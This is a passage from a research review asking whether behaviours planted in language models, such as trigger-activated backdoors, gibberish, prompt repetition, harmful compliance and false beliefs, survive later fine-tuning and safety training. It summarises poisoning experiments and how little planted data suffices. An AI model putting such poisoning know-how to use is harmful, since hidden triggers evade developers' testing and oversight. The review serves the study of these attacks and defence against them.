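A and B both have degree 4. With A, the network can find z₁ on its own, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. With B, no bit is useful by itself, so the network has to find all four together. Abbe and colleagues define the "leap" as the largest number of new bits the network must find at once, which is 1 for A and 4 for B. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows like d for a leap of 1 or 2, and like d^(leap − 1) for larger leaps, and they prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks. With d = 100 bits, that is roughly a hundred steps for A and a million for B, ignoring constant factors.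 By this standard, a complicated condition takes few steps to learn if the network can build it up from parts that are useful by themselves.

### A worked example with a ten-bit trigger

Suppose a model receives 100 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and either acts or does nothing. The table compares four rules it might follow.

| | Always act | Act if one given bit is 1 | Act if ten given bits are all 1 | Act if an odd number of ten given bits are 1 |
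|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which it acts | 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Total influence | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Highest degree | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Information needed to name the relevant bits | none | 7 bits | 44 bits | 44 bits |
| Inputs on which no single flip matters | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Leap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

On every line, "always act" is the simplest rule, as the third premise would suggest, and parity is at or near the complex end. The dispute is about the ten-bit trigger, which is the closest of the four to a backdoor.

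Flipping one of the trigger rule's ten bits changes the output only if the other nine are all 1, which is true for one in 512 inputs. Summed over all ten bits, the total influence is 10/512, or about 0.02. The rule is about fifty times less sensitive than the one-bit rule because its output is nearly constant. A model that ignored the trigger would be wrong on only one input in 1,024.

The same rule is complex when measured by degree. With each bit written as x = +1 for a 1 and x = −1 for a 0, the rule is the product of ten factors of the form (1 + x)/2. Multiplying this out gives 1,024 terms of equal weight, one of which is the constant. The other 1,023 make up the small non-constant part of the rule. About two thirds of them (672) have degree 4, 5 or 6, and only ten, or 1 percent, have degree 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers* notes that sensitivity and degree are mathematically related,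 but the relation concerns sensitivity at the most sensitive input, not average sensitivity. When all ten bits are 1, flipping any one of them changes the output, exactly as for parity. Average sensitivity is still low because such inputs are so rare.

Description length also depends on how the rules are written. Naming the ten bits takes as much information for the trigger as for parity, but a list of the bit combinations that make the model act has one entry for the trigger and 512 for parity. A network can also compute the trigger with a single unit that adds up the ten bits and switches on only when the total reaches ten. The trigger's leap of 1 suggests that a network would learn it quickly, although the conjecture allows for exceptions, and with random inputs the trigger would appear only about once in a thousand examples.

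All of the averages assume random inputs. *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* (2014) defines a bit's influence relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and this choice matters a lot for backdoors. If an attacker builds a training set in which half the inputs contain the trigger and the rest are random, the average sensitivity of the trigger rule rises from 0.02 to about 5. Yet the rule becomes easier to learn, because each trigger bit alone now predicts the right action three times in four. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary inputs, the average falls back to 0.02, and the rule is almost indistinguishable from "never act" on those inputs.

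### Simplicity relative to what the model already knows

The network in the worked example has to find the relevant bits itself, but a pre-trained language model may already have a feature for a condition that would take pages to define letter by letter. One example is "the text was written by an AI". *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examined nine language models, with 124 million to 8 billion weights, that had not been fine-tuned for the task. A single direction in each model's internal activity separated its own output from human text well enough to rank a random pair, one text of each kind, correctly 93 to 99 percent of the time. A simple classifier fitted to about 25 examples of each kind did as well on text from unfamiliar AI systems as a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000, although full fine-tuning usually did better when both had the same data.

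In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model can pick out a feature, which they called extractability. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and added up how badly it predicted each new block of labels before learning from that block. This total is the feature's description length for that model, and it is smaller when the classifier learns the feature quickly.

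They then trained networks on data in which a target feature always determined the correct label and a spurious feature usually accompanied the target. They measured the evidence against the spurious feature as the share of training examples in which it appeared without the target. In the first experiment, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once that share reached 0.1 percent. When the target was "the first number equals the last", the network kept relying on the 2 even when the share was large. The two targets are about equally short in English, but for the network, the second took almost 1,400 times as many bits to describe.

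The pattern also held in pre-trained language models that learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Across 20 pairs of features, the models used the target feature more readily when it was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83 for four models. When the target was the easier feature, the models used it even if the training data did not favour it. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability caused this pattern.

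Reinforcement learning has a similar bias. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) gave the early language model GPT-2 prompts based on film reviews. They rewarded positive continuations if a target feature was present and negative ones if it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. The model needed contrary evidence in 5 percent of the prompts to stop relying on that word. In a task about counting spaces, where the target was much harder to extract, it needed 50 percent. With that much contrary evidence, the model also seemed to learn a disposition to write negative text whatever the prompt, instead of the conditional behaviour it was being trained for. The experiment used a small model and one pair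 of features at a time, and Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which training had failed, so it is only moderate evidence about modern systems.

A 2026 experiment compared many more features. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes. All the code passages were in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so the model could have learned either distinction. On new passages of Spanish prose and English code, it sorted by language. The researchers repeated this with 37 features and gave each a strength rating, as in chess, so that the difference between two ratings predicts which feature the model will follow. The ratings correctly predicted the feature in 92 percent of the pairs not used to calculate them. Language and altered spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest.

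The ranking seems to apply to behaviour as well as labels. When the researchers taught the model to be cheerful on one class and gloomy on the other, its tone followed the same feature as its labels had, at least in pairs with a clear favourite. A feature's rating depends on the model and the prompt. Harmfulness was a stronger feature in a model with 27 billion weights, and naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuning favour it more. AI agents did most of the work, and the researchers were only about 80 percent confident that the overall picture was right.

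### Which conditions are cheap, and which dispositions are not

A conditional behaviour is simple for a language model if its condition is already a prominent feature in the model. Replying gloomily to anything in Spanish should be only slightly more complex than replying gloomily to everything. Fixed phrases and random strings are probably simple conditions too, because the model in the 2026 experiment learned them more readily during fine-tuning than their effect on its internal activity would suggest. Conditions that require comparing distant parts of the input, counting things or judging whether a statement is false are complex. If a developer trains for one of these, the model may instead learn to respond to an easier feature that happens to be present in the same examples, or show the behaviour on every input. Anyone who plants a narrow behaviour should therefore check how narrow it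 is before testing how long it lasts.

Some dispositions are simple too, especially a constant manner such as formality. Others, such as honesty or always agreeing with the user, do not produce the same output on most inputs, even though they look constant. If the user's opinion is a single bit, yes or no, an assistant that always agrees copies that bit. This rule has a total influence of 1, which makes it as sensitive as the one-bit rule in the table and about fifty times as sensitive as the ten-bit trigger. Honesty is more complex still, because the right answer depends on the facts behind each question.

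Even a demanding disposition can take little new information to add if the model already has the abilities it depends on. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a new ability from fine-tuning that elicits an existing one. To measure how much information a model absorbs, they add up its prediction error on each training example before it learns from that example, then subtract the error the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. Using simplified models of learning, they show that one well-chosen example can be enough to identify which of many existing abilities a task requires. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one fits the example, the model gains ten bits of information about the rule. A model that can already tell true statements from false ones may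 need only a few examples to become more honest, whereas a model without that ability would have to learn it first.

The same paper shows why a rule that rarely applies has little effect on average prediction error. If a rule saves Δ bits of prediction error on a share π of inputs, learning it improves the average by only πΔ bits. A rule that saves ten bits whenever the ten-bit trigger appears saves about 0.01 bits per random input. By this measure, adding a rare conditional behaviour changes a model very little, far less than making it gloomy everywhere.

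The third premise is therefore safe to assume only when the two behaviours have the same content, and even then the condition may add very little to the description. A good test of whether simplicity predicts persistence would keep the content fixed, vary the condition from prominent to obscure, and measure the extractability of each condition before planting the behaviour.

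## Whether what is learned first is forgotten last

Learning speed is the measure of simplicity that researchers have compared most directly with forgetting. The best-known result is that image classifiers tend to forget last what they learned first. This is the most direct support for the second premise of the simplicity argument, that what a network learns first is harder to disturb. "First" here means early in training on a single task, not early in the model's whole history. Language models show the same tendency only weakly, and other factors often outweigh it.

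### Image classifiers trained on two tasks

Hacohen and Tuytelaars split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into two tasks of 50 classes each. They trained ten ResNet-18s, a standard type of image classifier with 18 layers, on the first task and then on the second, for 100 epochs each. Training on the second task included no images from the first. In the tests, the researchers gave each network the image and the task it came from, so the network had to choose among only 50 classes.

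After every epoch, they recorded which images each network classified correctly. As a formula, the learning speed of an image x with the correct label y is

learning speed(x, y) = (1/E) × (sum over epochs e = 1 to E of 1[f_e(x) = y])

where E is the number of epochs, f_e is the network after epoch e, and the square bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A network remembered an image, by their definition, if it classified the image correctly both at the end of the first task and at the end of the second.

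Accuracy on the first task dropped sharply once training on the second began. The networks mostly kept the images they had learned quickly, but almost immediately began misclassifying many of those they had learned slowly. The correlation between an image's learning speed and the share of the ten networks that remembered it was 0.995. The order was similar on two other image collections.

That number overstates how well learning speed predicts whether networks will forget a single image. Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped the test images by the share of networks that remembered them, then averaged the learning speeds within each group. With ten networks there can be at most eleven groups, and the first task has 5,000 test images, so an average group contains about 450. Averaging over that many images shrinks random scatter about twentyfold, so even a loose relationship across individual images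 can look like an almost perfect line.

Part of the result also follows from the definition of "remembered". An image that a network never learned has a low learning speed and counts as not remembered, although the network had nothing to forget. A cleaner test would include only the images that a network got right at the end of the first task and measure how many it still got right after the second. Judging by the epoch-by-epoch records, the pattern would probably hold, but the correlation might be weaker.

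Hacohen and Tuytelaars used learning speed as a stand-in for complexity, which they did not measure either. Their experiment therefore links forgetting to slow learning, and linking forgetting to complexity depends on the separate evidence that networks learn complex things slowly.

The second task was also close to unrelated training, since it contained none of the old classes and never rewarded a wrong answer about them. The result fits the prediction that simple functions outlast complex ones when the disturbance doesn't oppose them, as low-frequency waves outlasted high-frequency ones under random noise. It doesn't show what happens when later training directly opposes a behaviour.

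### Replaying old examples

The same researchers then kept a random sample of 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 images from the first task (4, 12 or 40 percent of its training data) and alternated batches of these with batches from the second task. This replay reduced forgetting without changing the order in which images were forgotten. Networks with a large sample remembered most of the images that the others did, plus some that had been learned more slowly. The larger the sample, the lower the average learning speed of the remembered images (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.966). Larger networks also remembered more of the slowly learned images.

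The most useful images to replay were those the networks learned at a moderate speed. The networks tended to remember the fastest-learned images without replay and to forget the slowest-learned ones even with it. When Hacohen and Tuytelaars dropped both extremes from the 40 percent sample, average accuracy across the two tasks rose from 79.2 to 80.6 percent.

The best images to replay were much the same whether the second task was classifying images from other classes, predicting how far an image had been rotated, or fitting random labels. This suggests that some images are easily forgotten whatever the later training is, although the evidence comes from choosing which images to replay, not from measuring the order in which images were forgotten.

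### Style, topic and facts

Language models also learn some things much faster than others. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, fine-tuned three models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. To see what the models were learning, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one thing changed. It might turn an abstract on leukaemia into one on financial fraud, recast it as casual speech, or replace its facts with false ones. The model's preference for academic style is then the average over all pairs of

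log p(academic version) − log p(casual version)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text.

The models learned the topic and style of the abstracts quickly, much of it within the first 1,000 to 10,000 documents. Adjusting the equivalent of 0.02 percent of the weights changed the models' preferences for topic and style about as much as adjusting every weight. The models learned facts slowly, and they learned fewer facts from large datasets when few weights could change. Zhang and Wu conclude that networks learn topic and style the way they learn simple features, and facts the way they learn complex ones.

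Zhang and Wu measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on ordinary web text. Most of that rise came from the models' shift towards biomedical topics and academic style, and only a small part came from lost facts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if simple things lasted longest, since the models' original preferences for topic and style should then have been the hardest to dislodge. The theory of spectral bias does predict this result for opposed training. Every abstract has a topic and a style, so every example trains against the model's old preferences, while very few examples bear on any particular fact.

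Some of this forgetting may only be a change in what the model writes by default. The shift was largest in the first ten or so tokens and much smaller after a hundred, by which point the topic and style are clear from the text itself. Zhang and Wu also stopped after one round of fine-tuning. To compare persistence directly, they would have had to then train the models on something else and see whether the new academic style outlasted the new facts.

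### Forgetting rates by type of content

Later studies cover more kinds of behaviour. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion weights on general data mixed with either legal or medical data, then compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. Default habits, such as answer length and hedging, drifted noticeably, as did robustness to changes in wording or language. Factual knowledge changed less. In one 80-billion-weight model, legal training raised a standard knowledge score by 0.4 percent but lowered a measure of multilingual robustness by 16.4 percent.

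Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, caused less and sometimes restored part of what fine-tuning had damaged. Default habits, the closest thing to dispositions in these tests, were not especially durable. Like style, they appear in nearly every training example.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tracked individual questions. An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others scores the same as before. They therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the share of such changes expected from guessing. For questions with k options, that share is

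(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

If a model answers four-option questions with 70 percent accuracy both times, about 3 percent of its answers would change from right to wrong by luck alone.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, as percentages of all questions. The last column is for a model whose developers trained the same base model to reason step by step.

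| | Forgotten after instruction tuning | Gained after instruction tuning | Forgotten after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| Language | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Logic | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Common sense | 3.7 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

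The models forgot much less mathematics than culture, the category that includes film recommendations, even though mathematics is hardly simpler. This is probably because post-training usually includes a lot of mathematics and reasoning, and little about films or sport. Mathematics also had the largest gains. In this case, later training that drew on an ability strengthened it.

These results show that forgetting is uneven, but not that models forget facts faster than skills. Harmon and colleagues grouped benchmarks partly by how similar their patterns of forgetting were, which exaggerates the differences between groups. The knowledge category includes counting objects, while history and law, which depend heavily on facts, come under liberal arts and showed little forgetting. Harmon and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer after training may mean only that the prompt no longer draws out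 what the model knows. Some of the models they tested, for instance, answered in the wrong format.

### Safety tuning and the order of tasks

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether it matters if safety tuning comes before or after other fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on a safety task and then on an ability such as answering science questions, or in the reverse order. The three safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on social stereotypes (BBQ), and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, and each training stage lasted 100 steps.

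In all nine pairings, the model lost more of the task it had learned first when that was the safety task. Accuracy fell by an average of about 18 percentage points on safety tasks when ability training followed, and by about 4 points on ability tasks when safety training followed. Different starting levels may explain part of this gap. The model scored 98 percent on BBQ, so its accuracy could fall a long way, but it scored only about 61 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50. It had probably also seen much of the material for the ability tasks in pre-training, so its performance on them did not depend on the 2,261 examples alone.

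BBQ appears to contradict the rule that what is learned quickly is forgotten slowly. The model reached 98 percent accuracy on it within 100 steps, but lost 43 points after training on science questions and 47 after training on common-sense questions. However, high accuracy after a fixed number of steps is only a rough sign of fast learning.

Ung and colleagues propose curvature as the explanation. The relevant quantity is the Hessian, H, a table that records how the gradient for each weight changes as each of the weights moves. If training on the old task has reached a low point of its loss and later training moves the weights by a list of amounts Δ, the old loss rises by about

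½ Δ · HΔ ≤ ½ ρ × (length of Δ)²

where ρ is the largest curvature in any direction. A sharp valley has a large ρ, so even a small movement does a lot of harm. ToxiGen and BBQ ended in sharper valleys than the other tasks, and sharpness accounted for 85 percent of the variation in forgetting. With only six tasks to learn first, this is suggestive rather than firm.

Sharpness cannot fully explain the forgetting, because the same safety task lost very different amounts depending on what the model learned next. ToxiGen lost 4 points after one set of common-sense questions and 38 after another. BBQ lost 47 points after the first set and 14 after the second, so neither safety task was consistently more durable. The second set consists of yes-or-no questions, and ToxiGen also requires one of two answers, which may be why they interfered.

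### Deliberate forgetting of skills

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to make a model forget on purpose. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on the correct answers to two-choice questions, then trained it on the same questions with answers picked at random. This is a form of opposed training, since the questions evoke the skill and the rewards ignore it. The researchers scored the result on new questions with

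forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½)

so that 1 means the model is reduced to guessing and 0 means it has lost nothing.

The results varied widely across about twenty tasks. On several tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell to 50 percent. On an easy set of school science questions, accuracy was still 86 percent, even though the model had learned random answers to the training questions.

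Across all the tasks, difficulty did not predict which skills the model would lose, although it kept its skill on easy science questions and fell to chance on a harder set, as the simplicity argument would suggest. Skills tended to be harder to remove when the model had been more confident of its answers, and when its internal activity varied more from question to question, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of a broader task. The second finding weakly supports the idea that general dispositions last. Neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget within a task.

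They also found that the questions the model learned first were typically the ones it forgot last, but the relationship was weak. It may also be partly circular, because they measured learning order by teaching the model again after it had forgotten. The model would be expected to relearn first the questions that had left the strongest traces.

Even a weak tendency for what is learned first to be forgotten last is surprising under opposed training, where the linear theory predicts that what is learned quickly is also reversed quickly. Differences in starting confidence may explain it. Zhang and colleagues counted a question as forgotten once the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 60 percent. An answer that starts at 99 percent has further to fall than one that starts at 70 percent, so it could take longer to reach that threshold even if its confidence falls faster.

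How much a skill suffered depended mostly on the skill itself, much as in the replay experiments, and surprisingly little on the choice of training questions. Training on random answers to science questions left the model's science performance largely intact but pushed its performance on sentence-comparison tasks towards chance. The loss was also shallow, because a simple classifier could still identify the right answers from the model's internal activity.

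### Predicting forgetting from two tasks together

A predictor that uses only the old task would miss the kind of interference that affected ToxiGen and BBQ. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tests one that uses both tasks. It rests on the fact that training on task A and then B leads to different weights from training on B and then A. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients, H_A and H_B the two Hessians, and η the step size. After a step on A, the weights have moved by −ηg_A, so the gradient of B has changed by about −ηH_B g_A. The next step, on B, therefore lands η²H_B g_A away from where it would have landed otherwise. The same reasoning applies in the opposite order, and the difference between the two end points is

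weights after A then B − weights after B then A ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two tasks' gradients. Most of its predictive power came from the second term, H_A g_B, which measures how strongly the old task's loss curves in the direction the new task pushes the weights. If the new task pushes the weights only in directions where the old loss is flat, this term is small, however complex the old task is.

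Kwapong trained small networks on pairs of two-class image tasks, first A and then B, such as telling 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3. When training on A ended, he stored A's gradient and the 20 strongest directions of its curvature, and discarded A's data. He calculated the size of the bracket during the first 20 steps of training on B, about 5 percent of the total, and compared it with how much of A the network eventually forgot.

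When forgetting was slow, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 for handwritten digits, 0.70 for pictures of clothing and 0.76 for photographs that a pre-trained network had converted into features. A standard alternative, which measures how far the weights important to A have moved, had correlations of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.35 respectively. When forgetting was fast, the alternative did as well or better, because the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary was out of date.

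The bracket failed when the network had only half learned the old task. Kwapong trained a small network directly on the photographs, where it reached only 78 percent accuracy, and the correlation for slow forgetting was −0.12. At the end of training on A, A's gradient was still 94 percent as large as B's, compared with 4 to 7 percent for the well-learned tasks. The network had not reached a minimum on A, so any movement along A's gradient changed A's loss directly. The bracket mostly reflects curvature and does not capture this effect. It could fail in the same way for a behaviour that a developer has trained only briefly.

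The bracket predicts forgetting from how two tasks interact. The same old task can have a large bracket with one new task and a small bracket with another, a difference that no measure of the old task's complexity could reproduce. But Kwapong ranked all pairs of tasks together, so some of the correlation may come from old tasks that are easily forgotten whatever task follows. The networks were also tiny, and in the slow cases they lost only about 1 percent of their accuracy.

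An earlier paper, Bell and Lawrence's *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), showed that the order of tasks affects how much a network forgets overall. They used a closely related quantity, g_B · H_A g_B, to choose the order. Sequences with the highest total curvature between neighbouring tasks led to 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points less forgetting than those with the lowest. This seems to contradict Kwapong's result, but a sequence that puts clashing tasks side by side also spreads similar tasks out, so a later task may refresh what the network learned from an earlier, similar one. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) derives upper limits on forgetting for a simpler class of learning problems, and these limits are also lower when similar tasks are spaced apart, provided each task has enough data. The limits depend on the amount of data, the distance between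 the tasks' best weights and the order of the tasks, but have no separate term for complexity.

### Whether early learning causes durability

Hacohen and Tuytelaars found their correlation in test images, which the networks never trained on. A network can get a test image right early on only because the image resembles training images the network has already learned. Learning that particular image early therefore can't be what protects it from being forgotten. Something the image shares with others must explain both why the network gets it right early and why it keeps getting it right.

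Typical features are a good candidate for explaining why images learned first are forgotten last. A photograph of an orange on a white background resembles many others in the training data, and training on those also improves the network's performance on this one. The network therefore learns the pattern quickly and ends up with a large margin between the right answer and the others. An unusual photograph benefits little from training on other images and may depend on a delicate adjustment of the weights. On this account, learning speed predicts forgetting because it reflects how much support an image has in the training data, and simplicity matters only to the extent that simple patterns have more support.

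Learning a pattern early could still make it more durable indirectly, by leaving more time to strengthen it. In a 100-epoch run, training can strengthen a pattern learned by epoch 5 for another 95 epochs, while a pattern learned at epoch 95 gets only five more. The deliberate-forgetting results fit either account, since confidence could come from broad support or from long training.

Researchers could test whether fast-learned images are forgotten last because of the images themselves or because the network learns them early. They could hold back these images, and everything that resembles them, until late in the first task, and then show them as often as the rest. If the network still forgot them last, their durability would come from the images themselves. The answer matters for behaviours that developers add at the end of training, because if early learning itself gives protection, even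 a very simple disposition could be fragile if it is learned late.

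## Four planted behaviours put through the same post-training

To measure how long whole behaviours last, rather than single facts or skills, researchers can plant several behaviours in similar models and give all the models the same later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They planted four behaviours during pre-training, and three measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, complying with harmful requests when a trigger is present, did not. This may be because it is arguably the most complex of the four, as the simplicity argument would predict. It could also be because safety training opposes it most directly and the models had probably never learned it properly.

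### Planting the behaviours

The researchers trained language models from scratch in five sizes, with about 0.6, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of general text. They trained a separate set of models for each behaviour and a comparison set with no planted text. To plant a behaviour, they made 0.1 percent of the text, or about 100 million tokens, invented conversations in which an assistant shows that behaviour, and placed these at random points in pre-training.

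All the models then went through the same post-training. It began with supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe replies to risky requests, and continued with preference training on the same two datasets. Whoever planted the behaviours had no influence over this stage, so the triggers did not appear in the training data.

Three of the behaviours are backdoors triggered by a fixed string in the user's message. In the first, the model replies with random characters. In the second, it repeats the prompt word for word, which could expose private instructions. In the third, it complies with a harmful request. The fourth behaviour has no trigger. Models with this behaviour learned wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons (for example, that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant) and arbitrary preferences in 50 comparisons between rival products.

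Zhang and colleagues describe the false beliefs as a global change to the model because they appear for any user who asks. But the beliefs are tied to a hundred specific comparisons, and none of the four behaviours shows up in most conversations. The experiment therefore compares only narrow behaviours and can't show whether a broad trait would have lasted longer.

### What remained after post-training

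Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if the models that had learned it still differed measurably from the clean ones after post-training. Each behaviour needed its own measure.

| | Gibberish | Repeating the prompt | False belief or preference | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it should appear | After the trigger | After the trigger | When a user asks for one of the 100 comparisons | When the trigger follows a harmful request |
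| Measure | Share of replies that a second language model finds very improbable | Largest share of the prompt repeated in any of up to ten replies | Whether the planted answer is more probable than the alternative | Share of replies that a safety classifier judges unsafe |
| Result after post-training | Up to 100% of replies | More repeated than clean models gave up to a hand-written request, except in the smallest models | Consistent shift towards the planted answer | No measurable increase |

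Of the four behaviours, the gibberish survived post-training most fully. Up to 100 percent of replies were gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models' replies were no stranger than those of clean models, so ordinary testing would have shown no sign of the behaviour.

The researchers also pre-trained models with less planted text. The gibberish still clearly survived when planted text made up only 0.001 percent of the training data, about a million tokens, and 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent. They chose gibberish for this test because it was their most effective attack, so the other behaviours may well need more planted text.

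Two behaviours that depended on a rare trigger persisted through both stages of post-training. These results count against the simplicity argument's conclusion that conditional behaviours fade.

It is harder to tell how much of each behaviour post-training removed. Most of the measures only make sense for a model that can hold a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues could not apply them before post-training and gave sample outputs instead. In these, one model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and another argued convincingly for the planted brand of printer. The final scores therefore show how much of a behaviour was present at the end, but not what share of the original that was. The gibberish can't have weakened much, because it still appears in nearly every triggered reply, but the beliefs could have weakened a great deal and still have counted as persistent.

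The measures also differ in how easy they are to satisfy. A small change in probabilities can count as a planted belief, and any sufficiently garbled reply counts as gibberish. Triggered compliance counts only if the model writes something a classifier labels unsafe, so a half-learned behaviour could pass the first two tests and fail this one.

### Why triggered compliance was missing

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) changed their explanation of this result between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they concluded that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, whereas planted conditional behaviours in earlier work had outlasted safety training. In the published version, they write that the models could not reliably comply with harmful requests even before any safety training. If so, post-training had little backdoor behaviour to remove.

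The models were weak, having been trained on only about 5 percent of the text used for the full versions of the same designs. According to the preprint, the largest model averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for a fully trained model of that size. The largest model scored 25 percent on the harder of two science tests, about what guessing would give. Printing random characters or copying a prompt takes little skill, but complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer.

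After post-training, the trigger still often made these models produce incoherent text, while clean models replied normally to the same prompt. The backdoored models had learned to respond to the trigger, and safety training had not erased this, but they were unable to do what the planted conversations showed. The condition is the part that is supposed to make such behaviours fragile, yet it seems to have survived in all three kinds of backdoored model.

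The preprint's explanation, that safety training removes triggered compliance, could still be right for a better model. The planted harmful requests came from the same collection as the safety data, so post-training taught the models to give safe replies to very similar requests without the trigger. Ordinary post-training also opposes the other two backdoors by rewarding sensible answers to ordinary instructions. But preference training pushes hardest against the kinds of answer that appear among its bad examples. In safety data, those are often harmful answers and hardly ever random characters or copies of the prompt.

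Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this in models that could learn the behaviour. They planted triggered compliance in four well-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights during supervised fine-tuning. The models then complied with over 90 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present. After preference training on clean safety data, models of every size almost never complied, even with the trigger.

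But the behaviour had not entirely gone. When the researchers planted a little more data at the preference stage, it returned, and these models picked it up more readily than models that had never learned it. The researchers therefore describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated.

A model can learn triggered compliance well and still stop showing it after training that opposes it, even if the trigger never appears in that training. Weak learning therefore can't be the only reason the behaviour disappears. It is unclear how much of the loss any further training would have caused, even training that didn't oppose the behaviour.

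In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the trigger's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many planted examples the model had seen. So triggered compliance can also fade under training that contains no harmful requests.

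This fine-tuning was severe, though. In a related test, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples cut the same model's score on easy science questions from 95 to 50 percent, partly because the model no longer answered in the required letter format. The backdoor may have disappeared as part of this general damage.

### Whether the missing behaviour was the most complex

The simplicity argument holds only if triggered compliance is more complex than the three behaviours that survived. Souly and colleagues sort planted behaviours by how they change the range of text a model produces. They regard gibberish and prompt repetition as trivial cases, in which the trigger makes that range collapse. False beliefs are one of the exceptions, because the model must keep writing normally and change only one point. Yet the false beliefs survived along with the trivial cases.

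Description length gives another ranking. Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured product at random in each of 50 pairs, and no rule can shorten a random list, so the choices take 50 bits to record. For a model that can already answer harmful requests, triggered compliance takes far fewer bits, because the model only has to recognise the trigger and stop refusing. For a model that can't yet write a coherent answer, the description must also cover how to write one. Triggered compliance was probably complex for these models, though it may be quite simple for a modern chatbot.

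The weak-model explanation is therefore closely related to the simplicity argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that triggered compliance takes more examples to learn than the other behaviours, which amounts to saying that it is complex. But this is evidence about learning, so it supports the simplicity argument's first premise, that networks learn simple functions first, and does not bear on the second, that what they learn first is harder to disturb.

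### What the comparison can exclude

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that standard post-training doesn't reliably remove behaviours with rare triggers. It can't show why a behaviour disappears, because the only one missing at the end was probably never fully present. It also can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of opposition, because the behaviours that survived are mostly simple and met little direct opposition, while the one that failed to appear is complex, at least for these models, and met a good deal.

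Telling these explanations apart would require a complex behaviour that safety training does not target and a simple one that it does, both learned equally well beforehand. In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a conditional behaviour in software agents survives supervised, preference and reinforcement training. Its persistence depends on how the researchers planted it and is stronger in larger models. The effect of model size fits the suspicion that model weakness limited the more demanding behaviour in the earlier experiment.

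### The slow decay of a language switch

Souly and colleagues tracked one planted behaviour as clean training continued, which can show how the behaviour declines; a single test after post-training can't. They took Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its pre-training and planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German after the trigger. They picked this behaviour partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no post-training. Even without a backdoor, such a model would often continue a harmful text, but it rarely switches language unprompted.

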